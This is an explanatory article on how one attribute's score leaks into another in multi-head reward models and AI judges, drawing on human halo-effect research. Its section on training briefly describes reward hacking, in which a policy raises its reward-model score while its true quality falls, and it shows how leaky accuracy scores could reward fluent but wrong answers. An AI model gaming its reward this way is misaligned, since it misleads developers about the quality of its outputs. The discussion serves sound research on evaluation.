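# Cross-attribute leakage and halo effects in multi-head reward models

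## What a multi-head reward model is and what leakage means

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI model. Developers train it on human ratings or preferences, then use its scores to train the other model, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's outputs. A multi-head reward model gives each output several scores, one for each attribute, such as accuracy, clarity or safety.

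Suppose two answers to a history question make the same factual claims, including that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 (it fell in 1989), but one is fluent and neatly laid out and the other is clumsy. Their accuracy scores should be equal. If the fluent answer scores higher on accuracy, its style has raised a number that developers will treat as a measure of factual correctness. This is leakage, a change in one attribute's score caused by a change in a different attribute. A policy trained on such a score earns a higher accuracy reward for better style. Leakage resembles the halo effect in people, a rater's tendency to let an overall impression or one striking quality affect the ratings of other qualities.

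### From ratings to a reward model

Reward models learn from two main kinds of label. The first is the preference pair: an annotator sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, treats as the standard choice. It turns two scores into the probability that the annotator picks one response over the other:

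P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one and r is the score. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response scores two points higher, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

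A preference label records which response won but not why. If annotators mostly choose responses that are both fluent and correct, a model can lower its loss by rewarding either quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard objective for single-score reward models does not require the model to separate what makes a response good, such as factuality, from features that merely accompany good responses, such as length or formatting.

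Absolute ratings ask more of the annotator. Each response gets a number for each attribute, as in Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, whose annotators rated correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness from 0 to 4. The model then learns by regression, with a squared-error loss:

loss = Σ_k (r_k(x, y) − ℓ_k)²

where ℓ_k is the annotators' rating for attribute k and r_k is the model's score for it.

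Until *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), no public dataset had both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so nobody could say which kind of label was better. The paper found that reward models trained on either performed about equally well. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the best regression model reached 93.0 and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch reached 92.7. Preferences captured finer differences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where two had the same helpfulness rating. Ratings produced scores that were easier to interpret. A regression score of 3 means "mostly helpful" on the annotators' own scale, whereas the strongest Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 and were meaningful only relative to other scores for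 the same prompt. This is a good reason to prefer ratings when a score is meant to measure a specific attribute, such as accuracy.

Once the reward model exists, developers use it on the policy in one of two ways. In best-of-n selection the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning the policy's own weights change. The common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts them to maximise

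E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's behaviour moves away from where it began. Both methods search for high scores, and so both will find whatever errors produce high scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, describe the result, reward hacking, in terms one can measure: the policy's score rises on the reward model it trains against while its score falls on a more reliable one.

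### One backbone, several heads

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and strip off the output layer that predicts the next word. What remains is the backbone. It takes in the prompt and response together and produces a vector of numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word). The vector at the final token, f, serves as a summary of the whole text. Each attribute k then has a head, in the simplest case a single list of weights w_k as long as f, and the score is the dot product of the two:

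r_k = w_k·f

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) presents ArmoRM, which scores 19 attributes using one backbone. To get a single number for ranking or training, developers take a weighted sum of the scores, R = c_1·r_1 + … + c_K·r_K. They either fix the weights in advance or use a small extra network to set them for each prompt.

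The design is also used for video. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026) uses a reward model in which one linear layer outputs five scores, including visual quality and factual consistency. Some models replace the linear layer with larger heads. The reward model in *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, has a frozen language model as its backbone and a small transformer for each objective that works on the last 50 output tokens. *Pragma-VL* (2026) has one small network for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then freezes both and trains another head to combine their scores. In each model, the heads have their own weights but share a backbone.

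Separate scores make a reward easier to inspect. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length, which nobody could see from a single number. Developers can also change the weights, say to put more on safety, without training a new reward model, and when a policy goes wrong they can look up which score drove the change. Several independent reward models would offer the same benefits, but Wang, Xie and Nakayama point out that running them all takes a lot of compute, while one backbone gives every score in a single pass.

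The evidence that extra heads also improve a reward model is mixed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues' five-attribute model scored slightly lower on RewardBench (92.4) than their helpfulness-only model (93.0). In *Pragma-VL*, however, a policy trained against a single-head reward model fell far below its starting point, though that is one comparison on one policy model. A stronger argument for separate heads is that people can read and adjust them, but this argument depends on each head tracking its own attribute.

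A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let a be an answer's real accuracy and b its fluency, and suppose the clarity head returns b while the accuracy head returns a + λb, where λ is the amount of leakage. The weighted sum is then

R = c_1·(a + λb) + c_2·b = c_1·a + (c_1·λ + c_2)·b

If a developer sets c_2 to zero so that style does not count, the total reward still increases with style at the rate c_1·λ. Raising c_1, the weight on accuracy, increases that rate.

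### Leakage as a causal effect

The λ in that example is a causal quantity: it is how far the accuracy score moves when someone changes the fluency and leaves the facts alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute on a single-score reward model in just this way, as an average treatment effect, the term that medicine uses for what a drug does on average. Their definition carries over to a model with several heads:

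leakage from j to i = E[r_i(x, y with attribute j high) − r_i(x, y with attribute j low)]

with everything else about the response, attribute i included, the same on both sides. A model with five heads has twenty such quantities, one for each ordered pair. They need not be symmetric. Fluency may raise the accuracy score a good deal while a corrected date does nothing to the clarity score.

Not every pair of attributes can vary separately, which complicates the phrase "attribute i included". A longer answer usually makes more claims that can be true or false, so verbosity is hard to change without affecting correctness. Overall helpfulness is even harder to separate from correctness, because a false date makes an answer less helpful and should lower its helpfulness score. Leakage is a clear notion only for attributes whose definitions allow one to change while the other stays fixed, such as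 fluency and factual accuracy. What counts as leakage also depends on the head. Srivastava and colleagues divide the features of a response into those that determine its quality and those that are spurious, which suits a model with one score. With several heads, the same feature can fall into both groups. Fluency, for example, belongs in the clarity score but is spurious in the accuracy score.

People who audit these models often start with something easier to compute, the correlation between two heads across a large set of outputs. If the accuracy and clarity scores rise and fall together, it is tempting to conclude that one contaminates the other. The conclusion does not follow. Put a and b on standard scales and let ρ be the real correlation between them in the outputs. The correlation between the two heads is then (ρ + λ)/√(1 + 2ρλ + λ²). Three cases:

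| Real correlation ρ | Leakage λ | Correlation between the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The heads are equally correlated in the first two models, even though the second leaks badly and the first doesn't leak. In the third case, the heads look perfectly independent, but the accuracy score still leaks. That could happen with expert answers that are correct but hard to read.

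Comparing average scores can lead to the same mistake. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scoring all the reviews with a single-score reward model. A comparison of averages seemed to show that the model penalised an opening vowel, when it was actually reacting to the typos. The apparent penalty grew as they added more typos. On several leading reward models, also single-score, comparing averages gave much larger effects than causal estimates did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment.

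A larger example comes from an AI judge, a language model prompted to rate responses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, examines the judge's ratings on four aspects, including truthfulness and helpfulness, for responses from a pool of 30 models to 60,829 prompts. Hard prompts lower all four ratings and strong models raise all four, which inflates the correlations whether or not the aspects are otherwise related. The Apertus team therefore removed the effects of prompt and model first. The remaining correlations were still high enough that the team judged responses on helpfulness alone. The adjustment cannot show whether the remaining agreement came from the responses or from the judge.

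### Where correlated scores come from

Psychologists who study job-performance ratings encountered this problem decades ago. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, distinguish true halo, the actual correlation between two qualities in the people being rated, from halo error, the effect of the rater's general impression on specific ratings. They found no relationship between the two, so a large true correlation doesn't indicate how much halo error the ratings contain. *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993) had already argued that ratings confound the two so thoroughly that applied researchers should stop using halo indices as outcome measures for the time being. In a reward model, the network that learns from the ratings and produces the scores is a third possible source of correlation.

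True correlation means that the attributes are correlated in the outputs themselves. Stronger policies tend to write better and get more facts right, so a reward model is correct to score their outputs higher on both. Forcing the two scores to be less correlated would make at least one of them less accurate.

Halo in the labels means that the raters made the error first. If annotators gave the fluent Berlin Wall answer a 3 for accuracy and the clumsy one a 2, a head that fits its labels perfectly will repeat the mistake. In a likely example from image generation, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people ranked AI images with more attractive faces higher, and the bias appears to carry over into reward models that learn from such rankings. Those labels were overall preferences, though, and a person may reasonably prefer an attractive picture,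 whereas an accuracy rating should not depend on other qualities of the answer.

Mixing inside the model can produce leakage even when every label is right. Suppose the backbone picks up fluency easily, since it is there on the surface of the text, but has only a noisy indication of accuracy, since checking a date takes knowledge. Let the noise have variance s². The accuracy head that minimises squared error will then put this weight on fluency:

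ρ·s²/(1 + s² − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6 and s² = 1, that weight is 0.37, compared with 0.39 for the accuracy signal. Improving the prose without changing the facts therefore raises the accuracy score almost as much as an equal increase in the accuracy signal does. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because fluency is useful evidence of accuracy in data where fluent answers are usually correct. A head that ignored it would do worse on a held-out test of the same kind. The weight on fluency is zero only if the two attributes are unrelated in the training data (ρ = 0) or the backbone registers accuracy perfectly (s² = 0). So a true correlation, harmless in itself, can lead to leakage.

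Label halo and internal mixing both make the accuracy score rise when someone improves the prose but leaves the false date alone. A developer who sees this rise knows that the accuracy head leaks, but has to check the ratings to find out whether it learned to do so from the raters.

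## How human raters let one quality affect another

Psychologists noticed the halo effect in human ratings about a century before developers trained reward models on such ratings. Edward Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, examined the marks that army officers gave their men for intelligence, physique, leadership and character. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, report that one rater's marks for the intelligence of 137 aviation cadets had a correlation of 0.51 with his marks for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. For three other raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

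Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too even. Fit men may be slightly more intelligent than unfit men on average, but hardly enough to explain a correlation of 0.51. If the raters had judged each quality separately, intelligence should also have correlated much more strongly with leadership than with physique, but the two correlations differ by only 0.07. Random error makes such high correlations even less plausible, because it pulls correlations towards zero. If 60% of the variation in each set of marks reflected real differences among the cadets, intelligence and physique would need a real correlation of 0.85 to produce the observed 0.51. Thorndike concluded that the raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" and that their general feeling about each man affected all his marks.

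This is suggestive, but Thorndike had no independent measure of the cadets to compare with the marks. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, objected that such correlations cannot show that the effect exists. People with pleasant personalities might really be better looking. Raters might also have tastes that happen to go together. A football player might like hearty manners and a brawny build, while a drama student likes wit and a lean face. Each would give a person similar marks for likability and looks without either judgment influencing the other. As with leakage, the test is to change one quality and keep the other fixed.

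### The warm and the cold lecturer

Nisbett and Wilson showed each of 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked French accent. He answered the same questions about teaching in both. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussion with students. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because you couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students said how much they would like him as a teacher, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

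Students who watched the warm interview liked the lecturer much more than those who watched the cold one, rating him 5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most of the warm group also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

He might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students. These students gave his appearance and mannerisms almost the same ratings in both versions. What he said and how he said it had therefore changed the first group's view of how he looked. He may also have softened his accent in the warm interview, which the silent films could not show, so the result for accent is less certain than those for appearance and mannerisms.

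When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said that it had not. They asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview said that these traits had made them like him less, which is close to the opposite of the truth. Most students stuck to their denials when questioned further, some heatedly. An annotator's sincere assurance that she ignored an answer's style when rating its accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that she did.

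Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people guess at a quality they know little about from one they can see. In the strong form, their overall impression changes their judgment of something they can see plainly, as it did with the lecturer's face. Accuracy ratings are open to the weak form whenever the annotator doesn't know the facts. For example, an annotator who doesn't know when the Berlin Wall fell may trust a date because the prose sounds confident. It is less clear whether the strong form can also affect ratings of a fact the annotator has looked up, since a date isn't a matter of taste the way a face's appeal is.

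Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which male students gave an essay higher marks if they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. Expectations formed before the rater sees anything can have a similar effect. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* (1988), students who had been led to expect a warm lecturer rated him as a more effective teacher, more humorous and less irritable than students who expected a cold one did.

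### Reading ease and judged truth

The nearest human parallel to fluency raising an accuracy score comes from experiments on single sentences. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance and the others at about chance level, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

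Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) may help explain why people tend to believe statements that are easier to read. He first trained participants on statements where ease of reading went with falsehood, and afterwards they tended to judge the easier statements false. People seem to have learned to trust ease of reading, presumably because it has usually been a reliable cue. A reward model learns something similar when it puts weight on fluency because fluent answers in its training data are usually correct. However, print colour is very different from prose style, and neither experiment varied how well the statements were written.

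### Assertiveness and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of style on people who were rating AI text. They began with ten types of error that annotators could mark as present or absent:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
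- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual error
- inconsistency with the information in the prompt
- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for these errors. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and some by people. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, so they can easily be missed in a single score. This is a reason to collect a separate accuracy rating, provided that annotators can judge accuracy independently of other qualities.

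An attention check gave the first sign that annotators couldn't judge each quality separately. Some of the responses they rated answered a different prompt. These came from the same model as the response shown beside them, so on average they should have been far less relevant but equally factual and self-consistent. Annotators correctly marked them down for relevance and inconsistency with the prompt, and left their ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged, as they should have. But they also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decided early on that a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it.

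Annotators may also mark factual errors for another reason. An annotator reading a summary of the wrong news article may check its claims against the article on the screen, find none of them there, and mark them as false. The instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but some may not have followed them. This explanation doesn't apply to self-contradiction, which an annotator can judge without looking at the prompt.

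In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied style by giving the models hidden instructions to write cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, in simple language, or in complex language. They collected 1,500 new responses, and separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, errors, and the assertiveness and complexity of the text. Because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the models actually made, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

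| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' figure | Hosking and colleagues' own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The real error rate was roughly twice as high in the authoritative responses as in the cautious ones, but the error rate crowdworkers reported was more than two thirds lower. They reported 57% as many errors as the check found in the cautious responses, and 9% as many in the authoritative ones. An accuracy head that fitted the crowdworkers' marks would score the authoritative responses as the most accurate of the three, when they were the least accurate. Complexity had no comparable effect, and the error rate crowdworkers reported barely changed with it, although the check found fewer errors in the complex responses than in the simple ones.

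Unlike many factual errors, repetition is visible without looking anything up, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why crowdworkers missed it. They found repetition in 2.3% of the cautious responses, compared with 4.2% in the check. For the authoritative responses, the figures were 1.2% and 10.5%. This looks like the strong form of the halo effect, in which an impression changes the judgment of something the rater can plainly see.

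These results depend on the check, which Hosking and colleagues did themselves, without outside experts and knowing what they hoped to find. They describe their marks as "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". The 300 examples cover five kinds of instruction, about 60 each, so the difference between error rates of 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses, and the 10.5% for repetition is about six. The evidence that crowdworkers failed to report factual errors is stronger, because the gap is large in most rows of the table. The cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instructions changed more than tone. Without the check, nobody could have separated a real change in accuracy from a change in how accurate the text seemed.

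The crowdworkers had good instructions, which told them to judge each error separately and look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to follow them. The task paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and median earnings were a little over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to read a prompt and two responses, answer all the questions and check the facts. Halo may partly be a sensible response to a task that requires more checking than it pays for.

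Overall quality also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Different people rated style and quality, so one person's mood can't explain these correlations. But as Hosking and colleagues say, the direction of cause is unclear. Assertiveness may raise the quality score, or better answers may sound more assertive.

They also found tentative evidence that raters' preference for assertiveness had carried over into a trained model. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, wrote more assertively than other models whose responses got the same quality score. Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning, was the least assertive for its quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. Two of the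 three researchers also worked at Cohere. The models are long out of date, but there is no obvious reason why assertiveness should influence human raters less now than in 2023.

### One criterion at a time

In most rating tasks, an annotator sees a response once and gives all the scores together. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, tested whether this makes the halo effect worse. They collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Workers rated them from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, each task covered a single criterion, and the researchers posted tasks for different criteria on different days. In the other, workers rated all five criteria at once, in shuffled order.

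Average ratings were nearly the same in both conditions, with a mean of 3.64 in each for the reviews. But when workers rated all the criteria together, their ratings of a given text differed less from each other. The variance across criteria fell from 0.54 to 0.34 for reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for profiles. This would be expected if workers were relying on a general impression instead of judging each criterion separately.

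Some of that drop occurred because workers in the all-at-once condition chose 3 and 4 more often and varied their ratings less from one text to another. Dividing the variance across criteria by the variance across texts roughly corrects for this and leaves a drop of about a fifth in both datasets. Rating the criteria on separate days may also have added noise, so lower variance across criteria does not always mean more error. A worker who feels generous on Monday and strict on Tuesday will give the same text different marks for reasons unrelated to its quality.

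The design had other weaknesses. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which condition ran first, and the order matters because many workers took part in both (137 of 549 for the reviews and 262 of 589 for the profiles). Someone who had already rated all five criteria together would have the others in mind when asked about one. The criteria also didn't include factual accuracy. Coherence, organisation and readability are closely related, and the experiment doesn't show how much a separate task would keep good prose from influencing an accuracy rating.

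Ito and Kashima also tried to remove the halo after the ratings were in. Their starting point is a statistical model that treats the rating worker j gives text i on criterion m as the sum

t_i + q_im + b_j + c_m

plus random error. Here t_i is the text's general quality, q_im is how much better or worse it is on this criterion, b_j is the worker's generosity and c_m is the usual level of marks for the criterion. The correction replaces t_i + b_j with an impression, μ_ij, which varies around that sum. If a worker gives one text high marks on everything, the model can now put this down to the worker's impression and take less of it as evidence that the text is good. A further change makes the amount of random variation the same for all five criteria.

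Ito and Kashima tested the correction by using ratings from five to ten workers who scored all criteria at once to predict the average of 100 ratings from single-criterion tasks. For the general quality of reviews, the full correction beat the starting model at every number of workers, and with ten workers it raised the correlation with the target from 0.31 to 0.60. Results for separate criteria were erratic. With ten workers, the correlation for the coherence of reviews rose from 0.08 to 0.52, but the correlation for the overall-quality criterion on profiles fell from 0.58 to 0.38. The correction is therefore least reliable for the separate criteria, which a multi-head reward model needs. Ito and Kashima acknowledge that the target may also contain some halo, because a worker who answers only one question can still answer it from a general impression.

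### Choices for someone running a rating task

The best way to reduce halo in a set of ratings depends on where the halo comes from. Write one person's accuracy mark for an answer as

a + λb + g + e

where a and b are again the answer's real accuracy and its fluency, g is how much this particular person happens to like it, and e is random error. If the same person also marks clarity, g goes into both marks and makes them more alike. The term λb is different, because everyone reads the same prose. If most people trust fluent answers more than they should, λb will be in nearly everybody's mark.

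Using separate raters for each attribute addresses g, because the person who marks accuracy and the person who marks clarity each have their own. Averaging over more raters also reduces g. Neither method reduces λ. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the people who marked factual errors never had to rate assertiveness, but assertive writing still misled them. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out this problem, because people who share a bias will agree with each other. Separate raters are still worth having if the budget allows, but no study described here compared them with a single rater who scores the same attributes in separate passes. Keeping the groups apart takes some administrative work. Hosking and colleagues blocked people from joining more than one type of task, whereas 169 of Ito and Kashima's review workers took on more than one of the single-criterion tasks.

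Ito and Kashima tested one attribute per pass. They paid 2 cents for a rating on one criterion and 5 cents for all five together, so a full set of separate ratings cost twice as much. Their texts were short. For longer answers, the main extra expense is the time raters spend rereading. Suppose an answer takes two minutes to read, ten minutes to check for accuracy and half a minute to mark on each of four other attributes. Marking everything in one pass takes 14 minutes, and five separate passes take 22. A compromise is to give accuracy its own pass and mark the other four attributes together, which takes 16 minutes. Nobody has tested this, but it spends the extra money on separating out accuracy, the rating that halo probably harms most.

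Fact-checking is the most direct way to reduce λ, since a rater who knows the answer has less reason to guess from the prose. Crowdworkers who were told to check facts still reported only a small part of the errors, so the instruction alone doesn't seem to be enough. It may have helped a little, but there was no comparison group without it. A stricter task could ask for a source for each claim and pay for the time it takes to find one. These studies didn't try that, and it could easily cost several times as much per answer. An AI assistant would be quicker, but Hosking and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on AI explanations that were convincing and wrong. The assistant's prose could therefore mislead raters in the same way as the prose they are checking.

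Changing the order of the questions costs nothing. Nisbett and Wilson asked students how much they liked the lecturer before asking about his looks, which may have strengthened the halo, but they didn't test the reverse order. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, annotators checked responses against a list of specific errors and then gave an overall score. Those scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than scores from people who had never seen the list. The researchers take this as proof that the list influenced the overall score. It may have, but the same people made both judgments, so their general impression of a response could also have strengthened the correlation. Asking for the overall score last still seems sensible. Alternatively, a separate group could give the overall score, which in that study added £0.30 per pair of responses to the £0.60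 for marking errors. Shuffling the criteria, as Ito and Kashima did, stops any one attribute from always coming first, but a rater's first answer can still affect the next.

Training raters is the most widely supported remedy but has the least evidence behind it. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, plenty of examples and a knowledgeable group of annotators, but they didn't test any of these. Recruiting such people and paying them properly would be expensive, and the pool would be smaller. A warning about halo would be easy to add, but I wouldn't expect much from it, because the Michigan students mostly assumed that the experiment applied to other people even after hearing it explained in full.

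The silent films suggest another approach, hiding the quality that causes the bias. When students could no longer hear the lecturer, they rated his appearance almost the same in both versions. For text, someone could rewrite each answer as a list of its factual claims in plain, uniform wording and give the accuracy raters only the list. A fluent answer and a clumsy one that both date the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1987 would then look identical to them. This adds a step for every answer, and the rewriting can introduce mistakes or drop a qualification that made a claim true. None of these studies tried this method on AI outputs, but it is the only option here that removes b from what the rater sees.

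## Halo effects in AI models that do the rating

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model to rate responses instead. The standard early example is the *UltraFeedback* dataset (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), which contains four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It assessed each aspect separately, using a written description of what each score meant, but was given all four responses to a prompt together.

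Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three human annotators on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with each annotator about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators only said which response was better overall, so the comparison can't show whether the truthfulness scores measured truthfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still takes its annotation prompts from the original dataset.

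A language model can also supply the reward directly, without a separate reward model. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model in training judges its own responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The judge assesses one criterion per call and is instructed to ignore every other quality of the response. Part of the reward is the share of criteria met. If such a judge passes the fluent but wrong Berlin Wall answer on accuracy and fails the clumsy one, the policy receives more reward for the wrong answer.

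### Which scores move when one quality changes

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for four aspects of news summaries were mostly much more closely correlated with one another than human experts' scores were. As with human raters, the correlations alone couldn't explain this, so they used controlled edits.

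The researchers defined eleven aspects of quality, such as grammaticality, coherence and non-contradiction (whether a text does not conflict with its source). They designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect along with any broader aspect that includes it. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower the scores for grammaticality and fluency but not the score for non-contradiction. GPT-4 made the edits to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Forty annotators judged which aspects the edits in a sample should affect, and 94.4% of their judgments matched the design when they had the most detailed definitions.

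The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell, on a five-point scale, after five of the edits.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
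| Unsupported details added | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Facts changed to conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 | 3.41 |

Leakage occurred in both directions. Spelling mistakes lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22 points, a third as much as they lowered grammaticality. Changing the facts lowered grammaticality by 2.78 points, three quarters as much as it lowered non-contradiction, although the sentences were still grammatical. In one edited summary, for example, a man recommended Apple tablets, when in the original conversation he had advised against them. Factual errors therefore affected the style scores more than the reverse. This is the less harmful direction for a developer who wants a clean accuracy score, but a λ of about a third from style to accuracy is still large.

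GPT-3.5 also missed some damage. Deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness score, and shuffling sentences barely changed the coherence score. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) that a judge can fail by reacting to an irrelevant edit or by ignoring a relevant one. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the relevant edits but worse on the irrelevant ones. Prometheus, a smaller model fine-tuned for evaluation, did worst on both.

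Each call in this experiment asked for a score on only one aspect, so the confusion can't have come from scores the model had already written. Vague wording didn't cause it either, since definitions of very different lengths produced nearly the same pattern. When Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, bad grammar and contradictions still lowered the score. They suspect that the models have a default way of evaluating text, which a named criterion only partly overrides. Telling the models to rely solely on the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking them to list problems before scoring, or to check in a second pass that the first had kept to the criterion, didn't reliably help either.

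All 18 edits made the texts worse, often severely. They show that many spelling mistakes lower a factual score, but not that polishing competent prose raises it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also long out of date. The later studies discussed here test parts of the problem, but none repeats every combination of edit and aspect on a current model.

Some results for AI raters are encouraging. *Measuring What Matters – or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a language-model scoring system and found that spelling errors had little effect on scores until they affected about 30% of the characters. That system gave a single score, so the result doesn't show what would happen to separate scores for content and style. In *MAWILE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna changed about 6% of its ratings on a graded scale after edits that preserved meaning, compared with 2% to 3% when it judged the same text again. However, its ratings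 moved in the right direction after only 63% to 65% of edits that should have changed them, and the test didn't separate one aspect from another.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a test that kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. If a response meets the criterion "recommends seeing a doctor", it should fail "does not recommend seeing a doctor". Across 1,000 medical conversations, the verdict flipped as it should have for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of LLaMA's. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the verdicts stayed the same so often that they must depend heavily on something other than the criterion, and a general impression of the response is an obvious candidate.

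Newer models' scores are also highly correlated, but these correlations are ambiguous in the same way as the earlier ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) collected 12,000 judgments from GPT-4o and ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on one factor, with weights of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81.

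### AI essay raters and trained humans

It is harder to establish whether AI judges have more halo than people. Sunkavalli (2026) tried to find out in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any scores. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, marked 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked each essay.

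Sunkavalli measured halo using a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that predicts each mark from how good the essay is, how severe the judge is and how hard it is to score well on that competency. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one. For example, if the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 out of 200 on each of the five competencies, and the judge gives 160 on all five, each residual is +40. One such essay is weak evidence of halo, since the judge may have detected real merit that others missed. But if a judge's residuals on different competencies rise and fall together across hundreds of essays, something other than the essays' general quality is affecting its marks on several competencies at once. Sunkavalli therefore measured halo as the correlation between residuals on two competencies, averaged over all pairs.

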